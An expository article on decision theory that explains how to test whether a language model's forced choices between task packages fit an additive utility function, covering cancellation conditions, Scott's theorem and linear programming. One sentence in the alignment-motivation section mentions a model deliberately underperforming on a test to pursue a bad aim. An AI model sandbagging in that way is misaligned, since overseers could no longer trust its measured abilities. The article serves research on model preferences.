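# Testing whether an AI system's choices fit an additive utility function

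## What it means for choices to fit an additive utility function

An additive utility function gives each part of an option a number and ranks whole options by the sum of those numbers. Economists and psychologists have used such functions to describe how people weigh one feature against another, such as a flat's rent against its distance from work. We can also ask whether such a function describes the choices that a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, makes when it is given options.

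Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two packages of work, each consisting of one writing task (A, B or C) and one coding task (X, Y or Z). There are nine possible packages, from (A, X) to (C, Z), and 36 pairs to offer. Each package is an *option*. The writing task and the coding task are its *components*, and each component has three *levels*. The model's choices fit an additive utility function if we can assign a number to each of the six tasks so that the model always chooses the package whose two numbers have the larger sum.

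*A Model of Riskless Choice* (Adams and Fagot, 1956) works out what this condition means for options with two components. The options were applicants for an executive job, whom an imaginary employer compared on intelligence and ability to handle people.

### Preference and ordinal utility

In choice theory, to *prefer* one package to another is to choose it when both are on offer, and to be *indifferent* is to treat them as equally good. Neither term implies anything about feelings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use a model's "preferences" to mean only that it behaves as if an ordering had produced its choices. Both terms can be defined using a single relation, "at least as good as". The model prefers (A, X) to (B, Y) if (A, X) is at least as good as (B, Y) but (B, Y) is not at least as good as (A, X). It is indifferent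 if each is at least as good as the other.

A ranking is *complete* if, of any two packages, one is at least as good as the other. It is *transitive* if, whenever package A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Both conditions are stronger than they sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences. Adams and Fagot thought it very unlikely that indifference is transitive where many options lie close together in value. In a long row of packages, a chooser may be unable to tell each one from its neighbour but still see a clear difference between the first and the last.

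An *ordinal utility function* assigns numbers to whole options so that the numbers reproduce the options' ranking. Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set has one. To construct it, let each package's utility be the number of packages it is at least as good as, including itself. If package p is at least as good as package q, then by transitivity p is also at least as good as everything q is at least as good as, so p's count is at least as high as q's. If p ranks strictly above q, then p's count is higher, because it includes p itself and q's count does not. With nine packages and no ties, the utilities run from 9 down to 1. Conversely, any ranking with an ordinal utility function must be complete and transitive, because the order of numbers is, so choices that form a cycle have no ordinal utility function.

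So finding an ordinal utility function is equivalent to finding that the choices are complete and transitive. Random answers would rarely pass this test. If a model answered all 36 comparisons by coin toss, there would be about 69 billion equally likely patterns of answers, and only 362,880 of them, roughly one in 190,000, would form a ranking. But once we know the choices form a ranking, the utility function adds no information. Its numbers are also largely arbitrary. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of preferences in 23 language models, explains that any other numbers in the same order fit equally well. The numbers also don't show whether (A, X) ranked first because of the writing task, the coding task or something specific to the pair.

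### What additivity adds

An additive utility function has to build the number for a package out of its parts. Write u for the numbers of the writing tasks and v for those of the coding tasks. The condition is that, for all writing tasks w and w′ and all coding tasks c and c′,

(w, c) is at least as good as (w′, c′) if and only if u(w) + v(c) ≥ u(w′) + v(c′).

Here is one such function, with the number of each task in brackets and the totals in the cells:

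| | X (5) | Y (1) | Z (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (6)** | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| **B (3)** | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| **C (0)** | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A model that fits this table chooses (B, X) over (A, Y), because changing A to B lowers utility by 3 and changing Y to X raises it by 4.

The hypothesis is only that some such numbers exist. Adams and Fagot distinguished it from the stronger hypothesis that utilities measured by other means, such as from choices between gambles, are additive. Choices alone can refute the weaker hypothesis, so testing it doesn't require looking inside the chooser.

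The simplest prediction of an additive utility function is *independence*, which means that the model's ranking of two coding tasks doesn't depend on the writing task paired with them, and its ranking of two writing tasks doesn't depend on the coding task. If the model chooses (A, X) over (A, Y), then u(A) + v(X) > u(A) + v(Y). Subtracting u(A) from both sides gives v(X) > v(Y), so the model must also choose X over Y when the coding task is B or C.

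Four packages are enough to produce a ranking that no additive utility function fits. Let A be an essay on sorting algorithms and B a poem about the sea; let X be a sorting routine and Y a program that draws waves. A model that prefers its two tasks to match might rank the packages, from best to worst, (A, X), (A, Y), (B, Y), (B, X). This ranking is complete and transitive, and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 are a valid ordinal utility function for it. But no additive function exists, because the choice of (A, X) over (A, Y) requires v(X) > v(Y), and the choice of (B, Y) over (B, X) requires the opposite. Adams and Fagot give an everyday example in which a left shoe is worth more than a left glove to someone who already holds the right shoe, and less to someone who holds the right glove. Such preferences are not irrational, since the value of one part can depend on the other.

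Additivity rules out most rankings. Of the 362,880 ways to rank nine packages without ties, 1,512 satisfy independence for both components, and 1,296, or one in 280, fit an additive function. (The other 216 break *cancellation conditions*, which tie several comparisons together at once.)

Additivity is so restrictive that a few choices can predict many others. Suppose four choices show A above B, B above C, X above Y and Y above Z. Independence and transitivity then settle 27 of the 36 comparisons: the 18 in which the two packages share a task, and the nine in which one package has both the better writing task and the better coding task. The remaining nine trade a better writing task against a better coding task, and additivity rules out some combinations of answers to these too. With transitivity alone, it takes at least eight choices to rank the nine packages. Adams and Fagot made the same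 comparison for their experiment, which had 16 applicants and therefore 120 pairs. Deriving all the other choices took 15 choices under the ordinal theory, but only six to eight under the additive theory. Those six to eight were identified from a completed table of choices, however, and an experimenter starting without any data would not know which ones to ask for.

### Three things that can add up

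"Additive" can mean three different hypotheses about utility, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Utility may add over the *attributes* of a single option, as with the job applicants. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose which of two questions to answer, then estimated how much each feature of a question, such as the quality of its prose or the risk of a harmful answer, made the models more or less likely to choose it. They gave each level of each feature one coefficient and scored a question by summing its coefficients, so they assumed additivity rather than testing it.

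It may also add over the *items in a bundle or sequence*. Classical economists often took the utility of a basket of goods to be the sum of the utilities of the goods in it. The nine packages are an example, since each holds two separate jobs, although the mathematics is the same as for two attributes. When all the items come from one list, a stricter version uses the same function for every place in the sequence. The order of the items then makes no difference, and n copies of an item are worth n times as much as one copy. Adams and Fagot considered this second consequence very unlikely for large n.

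In *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, Gambee tried something similar with two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. He had them choose between single tasks and then between sequences of two tasks, and compared each sequence's rating with the sum of its tasks' ratings. The two correlated, though far from perfectly. An additive utility function requires only that the order of the sums match the order of the choices, not that the sums and ratings fall on a straight line, so the imperfect correlation neither refutes nor establishes additivity.

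The third possibility concerns the outcomes of a gamble. A chooser has the expected utility property if the utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. This doesn't restrict how the outcomes get their utilities. For example, the model that likes matching jobs could maximise expected utility with the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1. If it had to choose between a coin toss over (A, X) and (B, Y) and a coin toss over (A, Y) and (B, X), it would take the first, because the first has an expected utility of (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and the second (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Yet both tosses give it each of the four tasks with probability one half, so they would have the same expected utility if its utilities also added over tasks. A model can therefore pass every test of expected utility even if its utilities don't add over the parts of a package.

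### Why alignment researchers ask

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so it has a practical interest in what influences a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues argue that as systems act more on their own, the danger they pose depends increasingly on their goals as well as their abilities. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) argue more narrowly that a model cannot strategically pursue a bad aim, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test, unless its preferences influence what it does.

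Nobody can test every choice a model will face, but a compact objective that accounts for many observed choices would help predict the untested ones. Ordinary fitted utilities already do this in part. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated utilities from part of a model's choices and used them to predict the held-out choices, with a mean accuracy of 94.4 per cent across seven models and four subject areas. But these utilities give each outcome its own number, so an outcome that never appeared in a comparison has none. An additive function can score a new package by adding the numbers for its parts. Twenty writing tasks and twenty coding tasks make 400 packages with one task of each kind, and 40 numbers would rank them all, including packages never offered. Whether such a function would amount to a goal is a separate question.

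### Forced choices and random utility

Experimenters mostly collect the data by *forced choice*, in which the model must name one of the offered options. Mazeika and colleagues showed each model two short descriptions of states of the world, asked which it would prefer and told it to reply with a single letter. Because the order can affect the answer, they presented each pair in both orders and pooled the replies. This format forces preferences to be complete, since a model that is indifferent between (A, X) and (B, Y), or cannot compare them, must still name one. Its indifference can show only as a split in its answers over many repetitions. Wang and colleagues gave the choice a consequence by requiring the model to start on the task it had picked.

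Answers do split over repetitions, and a *random-utility model* is the usual way to deal with that. It treats each option as having a fixed utility, to which chance adds a disturbance at every choice, and the option with the higher momentary total wins. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a version in 1927 in which the disturbances follow a bell curve. If packages p and q have mean utilities μ(p) and μ(q) and variances σ²(p) and σ²(q), the probability of choosing p is

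P(p over q) = Φ( (μ(p) − μ(q)) / √(σ²(p) + σ²(q)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 gives each option a score θ instead and sets the probability at e^θ(p) / (e^θ(p) + e^θ(q)). Equal scores mean 50 per cent, a lead of one point means 73 per cent and a lead of three points 95.

Neither model is additive by itself, because every package has its own free score. The models become additive only when the analyst requires θ(A, X) to equal u(A) + v(X), and likewise for the other eight packages. This requirement is stricter than the ordinal one. Squaring all the totals in the table above preserves their ranking, but the squared scores can't be written as u + v. An AI system's choice *rates* can therefore violate an additive Bradley–Terry model even when its majority choices fit an additive utility function exactly.

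Both models also assume a single ranking beneath the noise. Chawla and colleagues tested that assumption on seven models and four sets of comparisons and rejected it in nearly every case. Their test assumes the noise has the same distribution for every option. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted lets the variance differ between options, so it can reproduce some of the patterns that count as violations in the test. It cannot reproduce a cycle in the majority choices, such as the one Chawla and colleagues found in GPT-OSS 20B. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin.

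## The exact conditions on a finite set of options

For now, we ignore noise and assume we know a model's ranking of all nine packages. Finite measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent judgements over a finite set of objects, gives a test for whether an additive utility function fits that ranking. Each choice imposes an inequality on the numbers assigned to the six tasks. An additive function exists exactly when no combination of these inequalities adds up to the contradiction that a number is greater than itself. Trying out numbers could find such a function but could not rule one out, because the next attempt might succeed even after a thousand failures.

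### Independence and double cancellation

AX denotes the package (A, X), and the other packages are written the same way. A model that chooses AX over AY but BY over BX violates independence. No additive utility function fits these choices, because adding their two inequalities gives u(A) + u(B) + v(X) + v(Y) on both sides, and a sum can't be greater than itself. With more than two components, independence means that if two options share a level of some component, changing both to the same new level leaves their ranking unchanged.

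Independence and transitivity leave open the nine trade-offs between a better writing task and a better coding task. *Double cancellation* links three of those. If AY is at least as good as BX, and BZ is at least as good as CY, then AZ must be at least as good as CX. The two premises require

u(A) + v(Y) ≥ u(B) + v(X)

u(B) + v(Z) ≥ u(C) + v(Y).

When we add the inequalities, u(B) and v(Y) appear on both sides. Cancelling them leaves u(A) + v(Z) ≥ u(C) + v(X), which is the conclusion.

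Adams and Fagot explain the condition in terms of gaps in utility. Suppose C is the best writing task and Z the best coding task. If the model chooses AY over BX, the gap from X to Y is larger than the gap from A to B. If it also chooses BZ over CY, the gap from Y to Z is larger than the gap from B to C. Together, these mean that the gap from X to Z is larger than the gap from A to C, so the model must choose AZ over CX.

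### A ranking that satisfies independence and still fails

Here is a ranking of the nine packages, from worst to best:

AX, BX, AY, BY, AZ, CX, CY, BZ, CZ.

In a grid, with 1 for the worst package and 9 for the best, it looks like this:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **B** | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **C** | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranking is complete and transitive, and the numbers in the grid are an ordinal utility function for it. The ranking also satisfies independence, because the numbers rise along every row and down every column. The model prefers C to B and B to A whatever the coding task, and it prefers Z to Y and Y to X whatever the writing task.

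No additive function fits this ranking. The model chooses AY over BX (rank 3 against 2), BZ over CY (8 against 7) and CX over AZ (6 against 5). A, B, C, X, Y and Z each appear once in the chosen packages and once in the rejected ones, so the two groups have the same total whatever numbers we give the tasks. But for an additive function to fit, each chosen package would need a larger total than the package it beat. A set of choices in which every level occurs equally often on both sides is called a *balanced set*, and it refutes additivity if all its preferences are strict. Adams and Fagot built a different ranking of nine options that no additive function fits because of the same three choices.

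An additive function would fit if the model swapped just two neighbours in its ranking, AZ and CX. The values A = 0, B = 2, C = 6 and X = 0, Y = 3, Z = 8 would then work, giving totals of 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 14 in the new order.

We can now account for the 216 rankings that satisfy independence but don't fit an additive function. If we fix the order of the tasks, with C and Z best and A and X worst, 42 rankings satisfy independence, and six of them fit no additive function. Three of the six contain the choices we have just seen and differ only in where BY falls. The other three contain the opposite choices: BX over AY, CY over BZ and AZ over CX. There are 36 ways to order the writing tasks and the coding tasks, and each has six such rankings, which makes 216.

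If the ranking of the nine packages is complete and transitive, we only need to check independence and double cancellation. Adams and Fagot state this as a theorem for any two components with exactly three levels each. If either component has only two levels, independence alone is enough. They had no comparable result for larger sets, where the conditions get more complicated.

### Scott's theorem

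Independence and double cancellation are cases of one general rule. The rule applies to any list of comparisons in which the first option is at least as good as the second, and the same comparison may appear more than once. If every level of every component occurs as often among the first options as among the second, then every comparison on the list must be a tie. There is one such *cancellation condition* for each length of list. Two comparisons give independence and three give double cancellation. Transitivity also follows, because if p is at least as good as q, q at least as good as r, and r at least as good as p, then each option appears once on each side, so all three must tie.

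Dana Scott proved in 1964 that a complete ranking of a finite set of options fits an additive utility function if and only if it satisfies every cancellation condition. Fishburn, in *Additive measurement*, credits the conditions to a 1959 paper by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, who needed them for a problem about probability.

The conditions are necessary. If an additive function fits, the totals of the first options on a balanced list must have the same sum as the totals of the second options, because both sums contain the same numbers. But each first option's total is at least as large as that of the option beside it, so a single strict preference would make the first sum larger.

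To see that they are sufficient, turn each choice into a row of numbers, with 1 for each task in the chosen package, −1 for each task in the rejected one and 0 for a task in neither. (A task in both also gets 0.) The three choices that refuted the ranking above become:

| | A | B | C | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AY over BX** | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **BZ over CY** | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
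| **CX over AZ** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An additive function fits the choices if its six task values give every row a positive total when we multiply each entry by the value of its task and add the results. The *theorem of the alternative*, a standard result about linear inequalities, states that for any finite set of rows, either such values exist or we can multiply some of the rows by positive numbers so that they add up to zero in every column, but not both. If we draw the rows as arrows from a common point, either they all lie strictly on one side of some flat surface through that point, or we can rescale some of them and lay them end to end so that they return to the starting point.

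Suppose that no additive function exists. The theorem then gives us rows and multipliers such that the multiplied rows add up to zero. Since the entries are whole numbers, we can choose fractions as multipliers and turn them into whole numbers by multiplying by a common denominator. A multiplier of 2 means we list the comparison twice. The result is a balanced list of strict preferences, which breaks a cancellation condition. Ties need only a small change. A tie gives a row whose total must be exactly zero, so we may use that row with either sign.

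This proof implies that whenever a ranking fails, there is a finite list of the model's choices that no additive function could produce, and anyone can check the list by counting. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, finds either that list or a set of values that fits the ranking.

Adams and Fagot reported in an appendix, based on private communications, that the general rule was not sufficient. Scott's later theorem shows that it is sufficient for finite sets.

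The ranking need not be complete either. If we have observed only some of the comparisons, all as strict preferences, an additive function fits them if and only if they contain no balanced list. Fishburn gives this as a slight modification of the same condition. This version suits forced choices, because a single trial can't end in a tie.

The cancellation conditions do not depend on what the levels mean. If an experimenter describes task A in two ways and enters the descriptions as two levels, a model may value them quite differently and still satisfy every condition. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) treat options as descriptions of actions. Their main postulate, a version of cancellation, allows a chooser to react differently to "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die". They cite an experiment in which 18 per cent of people preferred radiation therapy to surgery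 when the figures counted survivors, and 44 per cent when they counted deaths.

### Why a few simple checks are not enough

An experimenter might hope that checking transitivity, independence and perhaps double cancellation is enough to show that choices fit an additive utility function. Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as degrees of belief, listed some simple conditions that any ranking of events by probability must meet. One is a form of independence: adding the same event to both sides of a comparison must not change the result. According to Heifetz and Mongin, he asked whether such conditions were also enough to guarantee that some set of probabilities would produce the ranking. The same question arises for additive utility, because the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the separate cases that make it up.

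Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that the answer is no. Their counterexample needs only five items. Call them a, b, c, d and e, and think of them as five tasks that a package may or may not include, which makes 32 possible packages. Each task is a component with two levels, in and out. Suppose a model chooses

d over ac

bc over ad

ae over cd

acd over be.

Together, the chosen packages contain a, c and d twice each and b and e once each, and so do the rejected packages. So no values for the five tasks can produce these four choices.

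The four choices are a counterexample because they can belong to a ranking of all 32 packages that passes the simple checks. One can construct such a ranking by altering an additive one. Suppose the tasks have the values a = 2, b = 6, c = 10, d = 13 and e = 22, and the packages are ranked by their totals. No two packages tie. The first three choices come out as required, each by a margin of 1 (13 against 12, 16 against 15 and 24 against 23). The fourth does not, because be has a total of 28 and acd only 25. But no package has a total of 26 or 27, so the two are neighbours in the ranking. Swapping them produces the fourth choice and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

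The new ranking is still transitive, since no other package ranked between the two. It still satisfies independence, because acd and be share no task and together contain all five, so we cannot add a task to both or remove one from both. It also passes every check that involves three comparisons. Any contradiction must include the reversed choice, which goes against the old values by a margin of 3, so the margins of the other choices must add up to 3. No two choices meet this requirement and also make each task appear equally often on both sides. The shortest contradiction is the list of four above, and an experimenter who had checked only the shorter conditions would have wrongly concluded that the model's choices were additive.

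The same thing happens with two components once they have four levels each. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components*, gives an example. In our terms there are four writing tasks, A to D, and four coding tasks, W to Z, and the model ranks the 16 packages by these numbers:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| **B** | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
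| **C** | 15 | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| **D** | 24 | 30 | 33 | 36 |

The numbers rise along every row and column, so independence holds. Gonzales notes that the version of double cancellation for ties also holds, and working through the table shows that the full version does too. But no additive utility function fits the table. If one did, the tie between CY and DW would make the step from C to D worth the same as the step from W to Y. The tie between BW and AY would make the step from W to Y worth the same as the step from A to B, and the tie between AZ and BX would make the step from A to B worth the same as the step from X to Z. The step from C to D would then be worth the same as the step from X to Z, so the model would be indifferent between DX and CZ. Instead, it ranks DX at 30 and CZ at 27.

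This breaks a condition on four comparisons, which Adams and Fagot had described as transitivity for utility gaps. They suspected that the condition didn't follow from independence and double cancellation but lacked a proof, which Gonzales's table provides.

### How long the conditions have to be

For any particular set of options, there is a limit to how many different comparisons we need to consider. If some rows add up to zero with positive multipliers, we can discard rows until the number left is at most one more than the number of independent unknowns. Nine packages have six task values, but we can set one writing task and one coding task to zero, which leaves four unknowns and a limit of five comparisons. Adams and Fagot's theorem lowers this limit to three. The five tasks of the counterexample have a limit of six, and twenty writing tasks with twenty coding tasks have a limit of 39.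 These limits apply to the number of different comparisons, and the list can be longer because a comparison with a multiplier above one appears on it more than once.

No finite list of cancellation conditions is enough for finite sets of every size. Adams and Fagot report a result by Robert McNaughton, Scott and Patrick Suppes that no cancellation condition of length five or more follows from the shorter ones. However many conditions an experimenter checks, some ranking of a larger set of options passes them all and fails the next one. This is why *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes the finite cancellation axioms as an infinite list.

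The remaining question is how quickly the necessary length grows with the number of items. Fishburn studied cancellation in strict rankings of this kind in the 1990s, including in *Failure of Cancellation Conditions for Additive Linear Orders* (1997). He also proposed a conjecture about such rankings, and Marston Conder and Arkadii Slinko published a counterexample in 2004. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) belongs to the same line of research. The exact length matters less in practice, because solving the inequalities directly is easier than checking cancellation conditions one at a time. Four hundred packages make 79,800 pairs, and there are far too many lists of up to 39 pairs to check individually.

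### Why infinite sets need fewer conditions

Textbooks may give a much shorter list of conditions for additive utility: a complete and transitive ranking, independence, double cancellation and one or two technical assumptions. Theorems that use this list, such as the classic ones by Gérard Debreu (1960) and by R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey (1964), apply to sets of options in which levels can vary very finely.

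Suppose the writing and coding tasks can each have any length. A package is worse than some target when its writing task is 200 words long and better when it is 1,000 words long. *Restricted solvability* is the assumption that some length in between makes the package exactly as good as the target. Luce and Tukey made the stronger assumption that a matching length always exists, even without one length that makes the package worse than the target and another that makes it better. Debreu assumed instead that the possible lengths form a range without gaps, a property mathematicians call connectedness.

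With such an assumption, we can measure writing tasks in equal steps. We take the step between two coding tasks, X and Y, as the unit. Starting from some writing task w₀, we find a writing task w₁ such that (w₁, X) is exactly as good as (w₀, Y). The step from w₀ to w₁ is then worth one unit. Next we find w₂ such that (w₂, X) is exactly as good as (w₁, Y), and so on. Double cancellation and solvability together ensure that these steps are also equal when measured against a different pair of coding tasks. We can then number the writing tasks by counting steps, and use a smaller unit for more precision. Because every level gets its number this way, the longer cancellation conditions hold automatically. Fishburn notes that such theories use only the conditions on two and three comparisons. Gonzales adds that with three components that all satisfy restricted solvability, even double cancellation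 is unnecessary as a separate condition, because independence implies it.

Counting steps works only if a finite number of them covers any gap, which is called the *Archimedean* condition. When both kinds of task vary continuously, a model that always chooses the better writing task and uses the coding task only to break ties violates this condition, because no number of coding steps adds up to even the smallest writing step. No additive function fits that model's choices in the continuous case, but one does fit its choices among our nine packages. If the writing tasks have the values 20, 10 and 0 and the coding tasks have the values 5, 1 and 0, the writing task decides every comparison in which the two packages differ on it. So a finite test cannot distinguish a model that gives one component absolute priority from one that gives it a lot of weight.

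Solvability is a strong assumption, and additivity doesn't require it. It is false with three writing tasks, since there is nothing between A and B. Having a few finely graded components doesn't always help either. Gonzales constructs rankings of options with four components, two of them continuous, that satisfy the cancellation conditions up to a chosen length and then break the next one. In *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, Scott and Suppes (1958) made a similar complaint about the classical theory of weighing, which needs an infinite set of objects, and called its relations "utterly unsuitable empirically". They also conceded that relations which make good empirical sense often have no short description that guarantees a numerical scale.

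A few dozen packages offered to a model form a finite set. On a finite set, the longer cancellation conditions can fail even when independence and double cancellation hold, so an experimenter can't test only those two and rely on Debreu's theorem for the rest.

### Many functions fit the same choices

In the theories of Debreu and of Luce and Tukey, which use infinite sets, the additive function is also unique except for its unit and zero points. We can multiply all the utilities by the same positive constant, and add one constant to the utilities of all the writing tasks and another to those of all the coding tasks, but we can change nothing else. Narens (1974), in *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, observes that finite structures often have conditions that are both necessary and sufficient but no good uniqueness results, while infinite structures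 often have uniqueness, but only under assumptions that additivity itself does not require.

Here is the example function from the previous section beside two others:

| | A | B | C | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First function** | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Second function** | 14 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| **Third function** | 14 | 10 | 0 | 13 | 1 | 0 |

All three functions give the same ranking, from best to worst: AX, BX, AY, AZ, CX, BY, BZ, CY, CZ. But B lies exactly halfway between C and A in the first function, much nearer to C in the second and much nearer to A in the third. Changing the unit or zero of a function wouldn't change B's position relative to A and C. The model's choices among the nine packages therefore don't settle whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C.

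The difference would matter if someone used the numbers for anything other than ranking these packages. For example, someone might use them as utilities in an expected-utility calculation to predict whether the model would choose BZ for certain or a coin toss between AZ and CZ. The first function gives both options an expected utility of 3, so it predicts indifference. The second gives the toss 7 and BZ 4, so it predicts that the model takes the toss. The third gives the toss 7 and BZ 10, so it predicts that the model takes BZ.

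A strict ranking of a finite set always leaves some of this kind of freedom. In the first function, the totals of any two packages differ by at least 1, so we can change any one of the six numbers by less than 1 without changing the order. Only ties can remove all of the freedom. Adams and Fagot show that with m levels of one component and n of the other, a function needs at least m + n − 3 indifferences to be unique up to unit and zero. That means three for our nine packages and five for the 16 job applicants in their experiment. Three well-placed ties are enough for our packages. If the model is indifferent between AY and BX, between BY and CX, and between AZ and BY, then all the steps are equal, and we can number both the writing tasks and the coding tasks 0, 1, 2. Donald Davidson and Suppes assumed equal spacing from the start in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability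 and Utility*.

Adding options narrows the range of utilities that fit the choices, because each new level brings new comparisons, and each comparison bounds a gap between utilities. Narens proves that certain infinite structures with unique utility functions are the limits of sequences of finite ones, so the utilities become more nearly unique as the set grows.

Even when many functions fit the choices, some facts hold for all of them. In the ranking above, the model chooses BX over AY, so every function that fits must make the step from Y to X larger than the step from B to A. Adams and Fagot use this idea to define prediction. A set of observed choices predicts an unobserved one only if *every* additive function that fits the set implies it. Suppose we know only that the model ranks A above B above C and X above Y above Z. The first function fits these choices and puts BX ahead of AY by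 8 to 7. If we raise A from 6 to 10, the function still fits the observed choices, but AY is now ahead by 11 to 8. The data therefore don't predict the choice between BX and AY, although a program that returned only one of the two functions would appear to predict it.

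## From a table of choices to a verdict

We test a table of choices for additivity by checking whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. The system has one unknown for each level of each component, so six for our nine packages, and one inequality for each choice.

Adams and Fagot described a way to solve such systems by hand, removing one unknown at a time. To remove u(C), we rearrange every inequality that contains it to isolate u(C). Each result gives either a lower or an upper bound on u(C). We then replace these inequalities with new ones, without u(C), that require every lower bound to be less than every upper bound. If no inequalities are left at the end, the system has a solution, and we can find one by working backwards through the steps. Otherwise we end with the contradiction 0 > 0, and no additive function fits.

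Take the three choices that refuted the ranking in the previous section: AY over BX, BZ over CY and CX over AZ. We can set u(A) and v(X) to zero, because the zero points are arbitrary. The inequalities are then

v(Y) > u(B)

u(B) + v(Z) > u(C) + v(Y)

u(C) > v(Z).

The lower bound on u(C) is v(Z), and the upper bound is u(B) + v(Z) − v(Y). The lower bound is less than the upper bound only if u(B) > v(Y), which contradicts the inequality at the top.

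The drawback is that the system can grow as we remove unknowns. If an unknown has ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds, removing it means pairing each lower bound with each upper bound, which gives a hundred inequalities. Linear programming avoids this growth.

### The linear program

Mallows and Vanderbei (2015), in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, study the same problem under a different name. They ask which rankings of the cells of a table we can produce by adding a number for the row to a number for the column. In our notation, their program is:

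maximise ε, subject to

u(w) + v(c) ≥ u(w′) + v(c′) + ε whenever the model chose (w, c) over (w′, c′),

0 ≤ u(w) ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ v(c) ≤ 1 for every task.

Here ε is the smallest margin by which any chosen package beats the package it was chosen over. The limits of 0 and 1 normalise the values. Without them, doubling all the values would double every margin, and there would be no largest ε. If the largest ε is positive, the program has found an additive utility function that fits the choices, and if it is zero, none exists. It can't be negative, because setting every value to zero always gives ε = 0. We enter a tie as an equation without ε.

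A complete ranking of nine packages needs only eight inequalities, one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, since the other 28 follow by addition. If we have observed only some of the comparisons, we enter every one we observed. An ordinary solver can handle all the comparisons even for four hundred packages.

Here again is the failing ranking, from worst to best:

AX, BX, AY, BY, AZ, CX, CY, BZ, CZ.

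For this ranking, the program returns ε = 0 and, as a by-product of solving, a multiplier for each of the eight inequalities. Five multipliers are zero. The other three, for AY over BX, CX over AZ and BZ over CY, are one third each. Multiplying them by 3 gives each of these inequalities a weight of 1, so they form the balanced set that ruled out an additive utility function for this ranking.

This works for every ranking that fails. When the largest ε is zero, the solver returns multipliers of the kind that the theorem of the alternative guarantees, and these always yield a balanced list of choices. Another common version of the program drops the limits and requires every margin to be at least 1. This version has no solution (it is *infeasible*) exactly when no additive function fits, and the solver then returns the same kind of multipliers as proof.

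The proof matters because solvers work with rounded decimals, so an ε of 0.000000001 might be a real margin or a rounding error. A balanced list removes that doubt. In *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux*, Araujo, Black and colleagues (2023) conjecture that with two components there is always a simple list, in which no package appears more than once.

### One reversed choice

Suppose the model had chosen AZ over CX instead of CX over AZ. The two packages are neighbours in the ranking, so the other 35 choices stay the same. The values 0, 1 and 4 for A, B and C, and 0, 2 and 5.5 for X, Y and Z, now fit. They give totals of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 9.5 in the new order.

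The smallest margin is 0.5, or one eleventh after we divide all the values by 5.5 to bring them within the limits. The program finds a function with a margin of one eighth, the one from the previous section (0, 2, 6 and 0, 3, 8) divided by 8. No function has a larger margin. If we add the margin of AY over BX twice, CX over BY once, CY over AZ twice and BZ over CY three times, everything cancels except v(Z) − v(X), which is at most 1. Since these eight margins add up to at most 1, the smallest can't be larger than one eighth. The margin doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers one package to another, since it depends only on the order of the packages.

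So one answer out of 36 changes the verdict, and we can't tell which answer was wrong. Reversing any one of the three choices in the balanced set would work:

| Choice reversed | A, B, C | X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| CX over AZ | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 2, 5.5 |
| AY over BX | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 1, 5 |
| BZ over CY | 0, 2, 7 | 0, 3, 6 |

Real choosers make errors. If a model has an additive utility function but answers each pair wrongly 5 per cent of the time, independently, it has only a 16 per cent chance of answering all 36 questions correctly. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to about 96 per cent. This assumes that errors are independent across repetitions. Repetition doesn't correct an error that recurs every time, such as a preference for whichever option comes first.

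### Counting reversals and measuring their size

A simple way to allow for error is to find the smallest number of choices we must reverse before an additive function fits. For the failing ranking, that number is one. Houtman and Maks proposed a similar measure for consumer choices in 1985. To compute the number, we add a yes-or-no variable for whether to reverse each choice, which makes the problem much harder than the original linear program. *Preference Regression* (Caradonna, 2023) notes that most measures of inconsistency in choice data are similarly hard to compute.

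Counting reversals treats all errors as equally likely. If every answer has the same chance of being wrong, below one half, and the errors are independent, then the additive ranking that requires the fewest reversals is the one most likely to have produced the data. But errors should be more common when two packages are close in value. Choosing the worst package over the best should therefore be a less likely error than misranking AZ and CX, yet each counts as one reversal.

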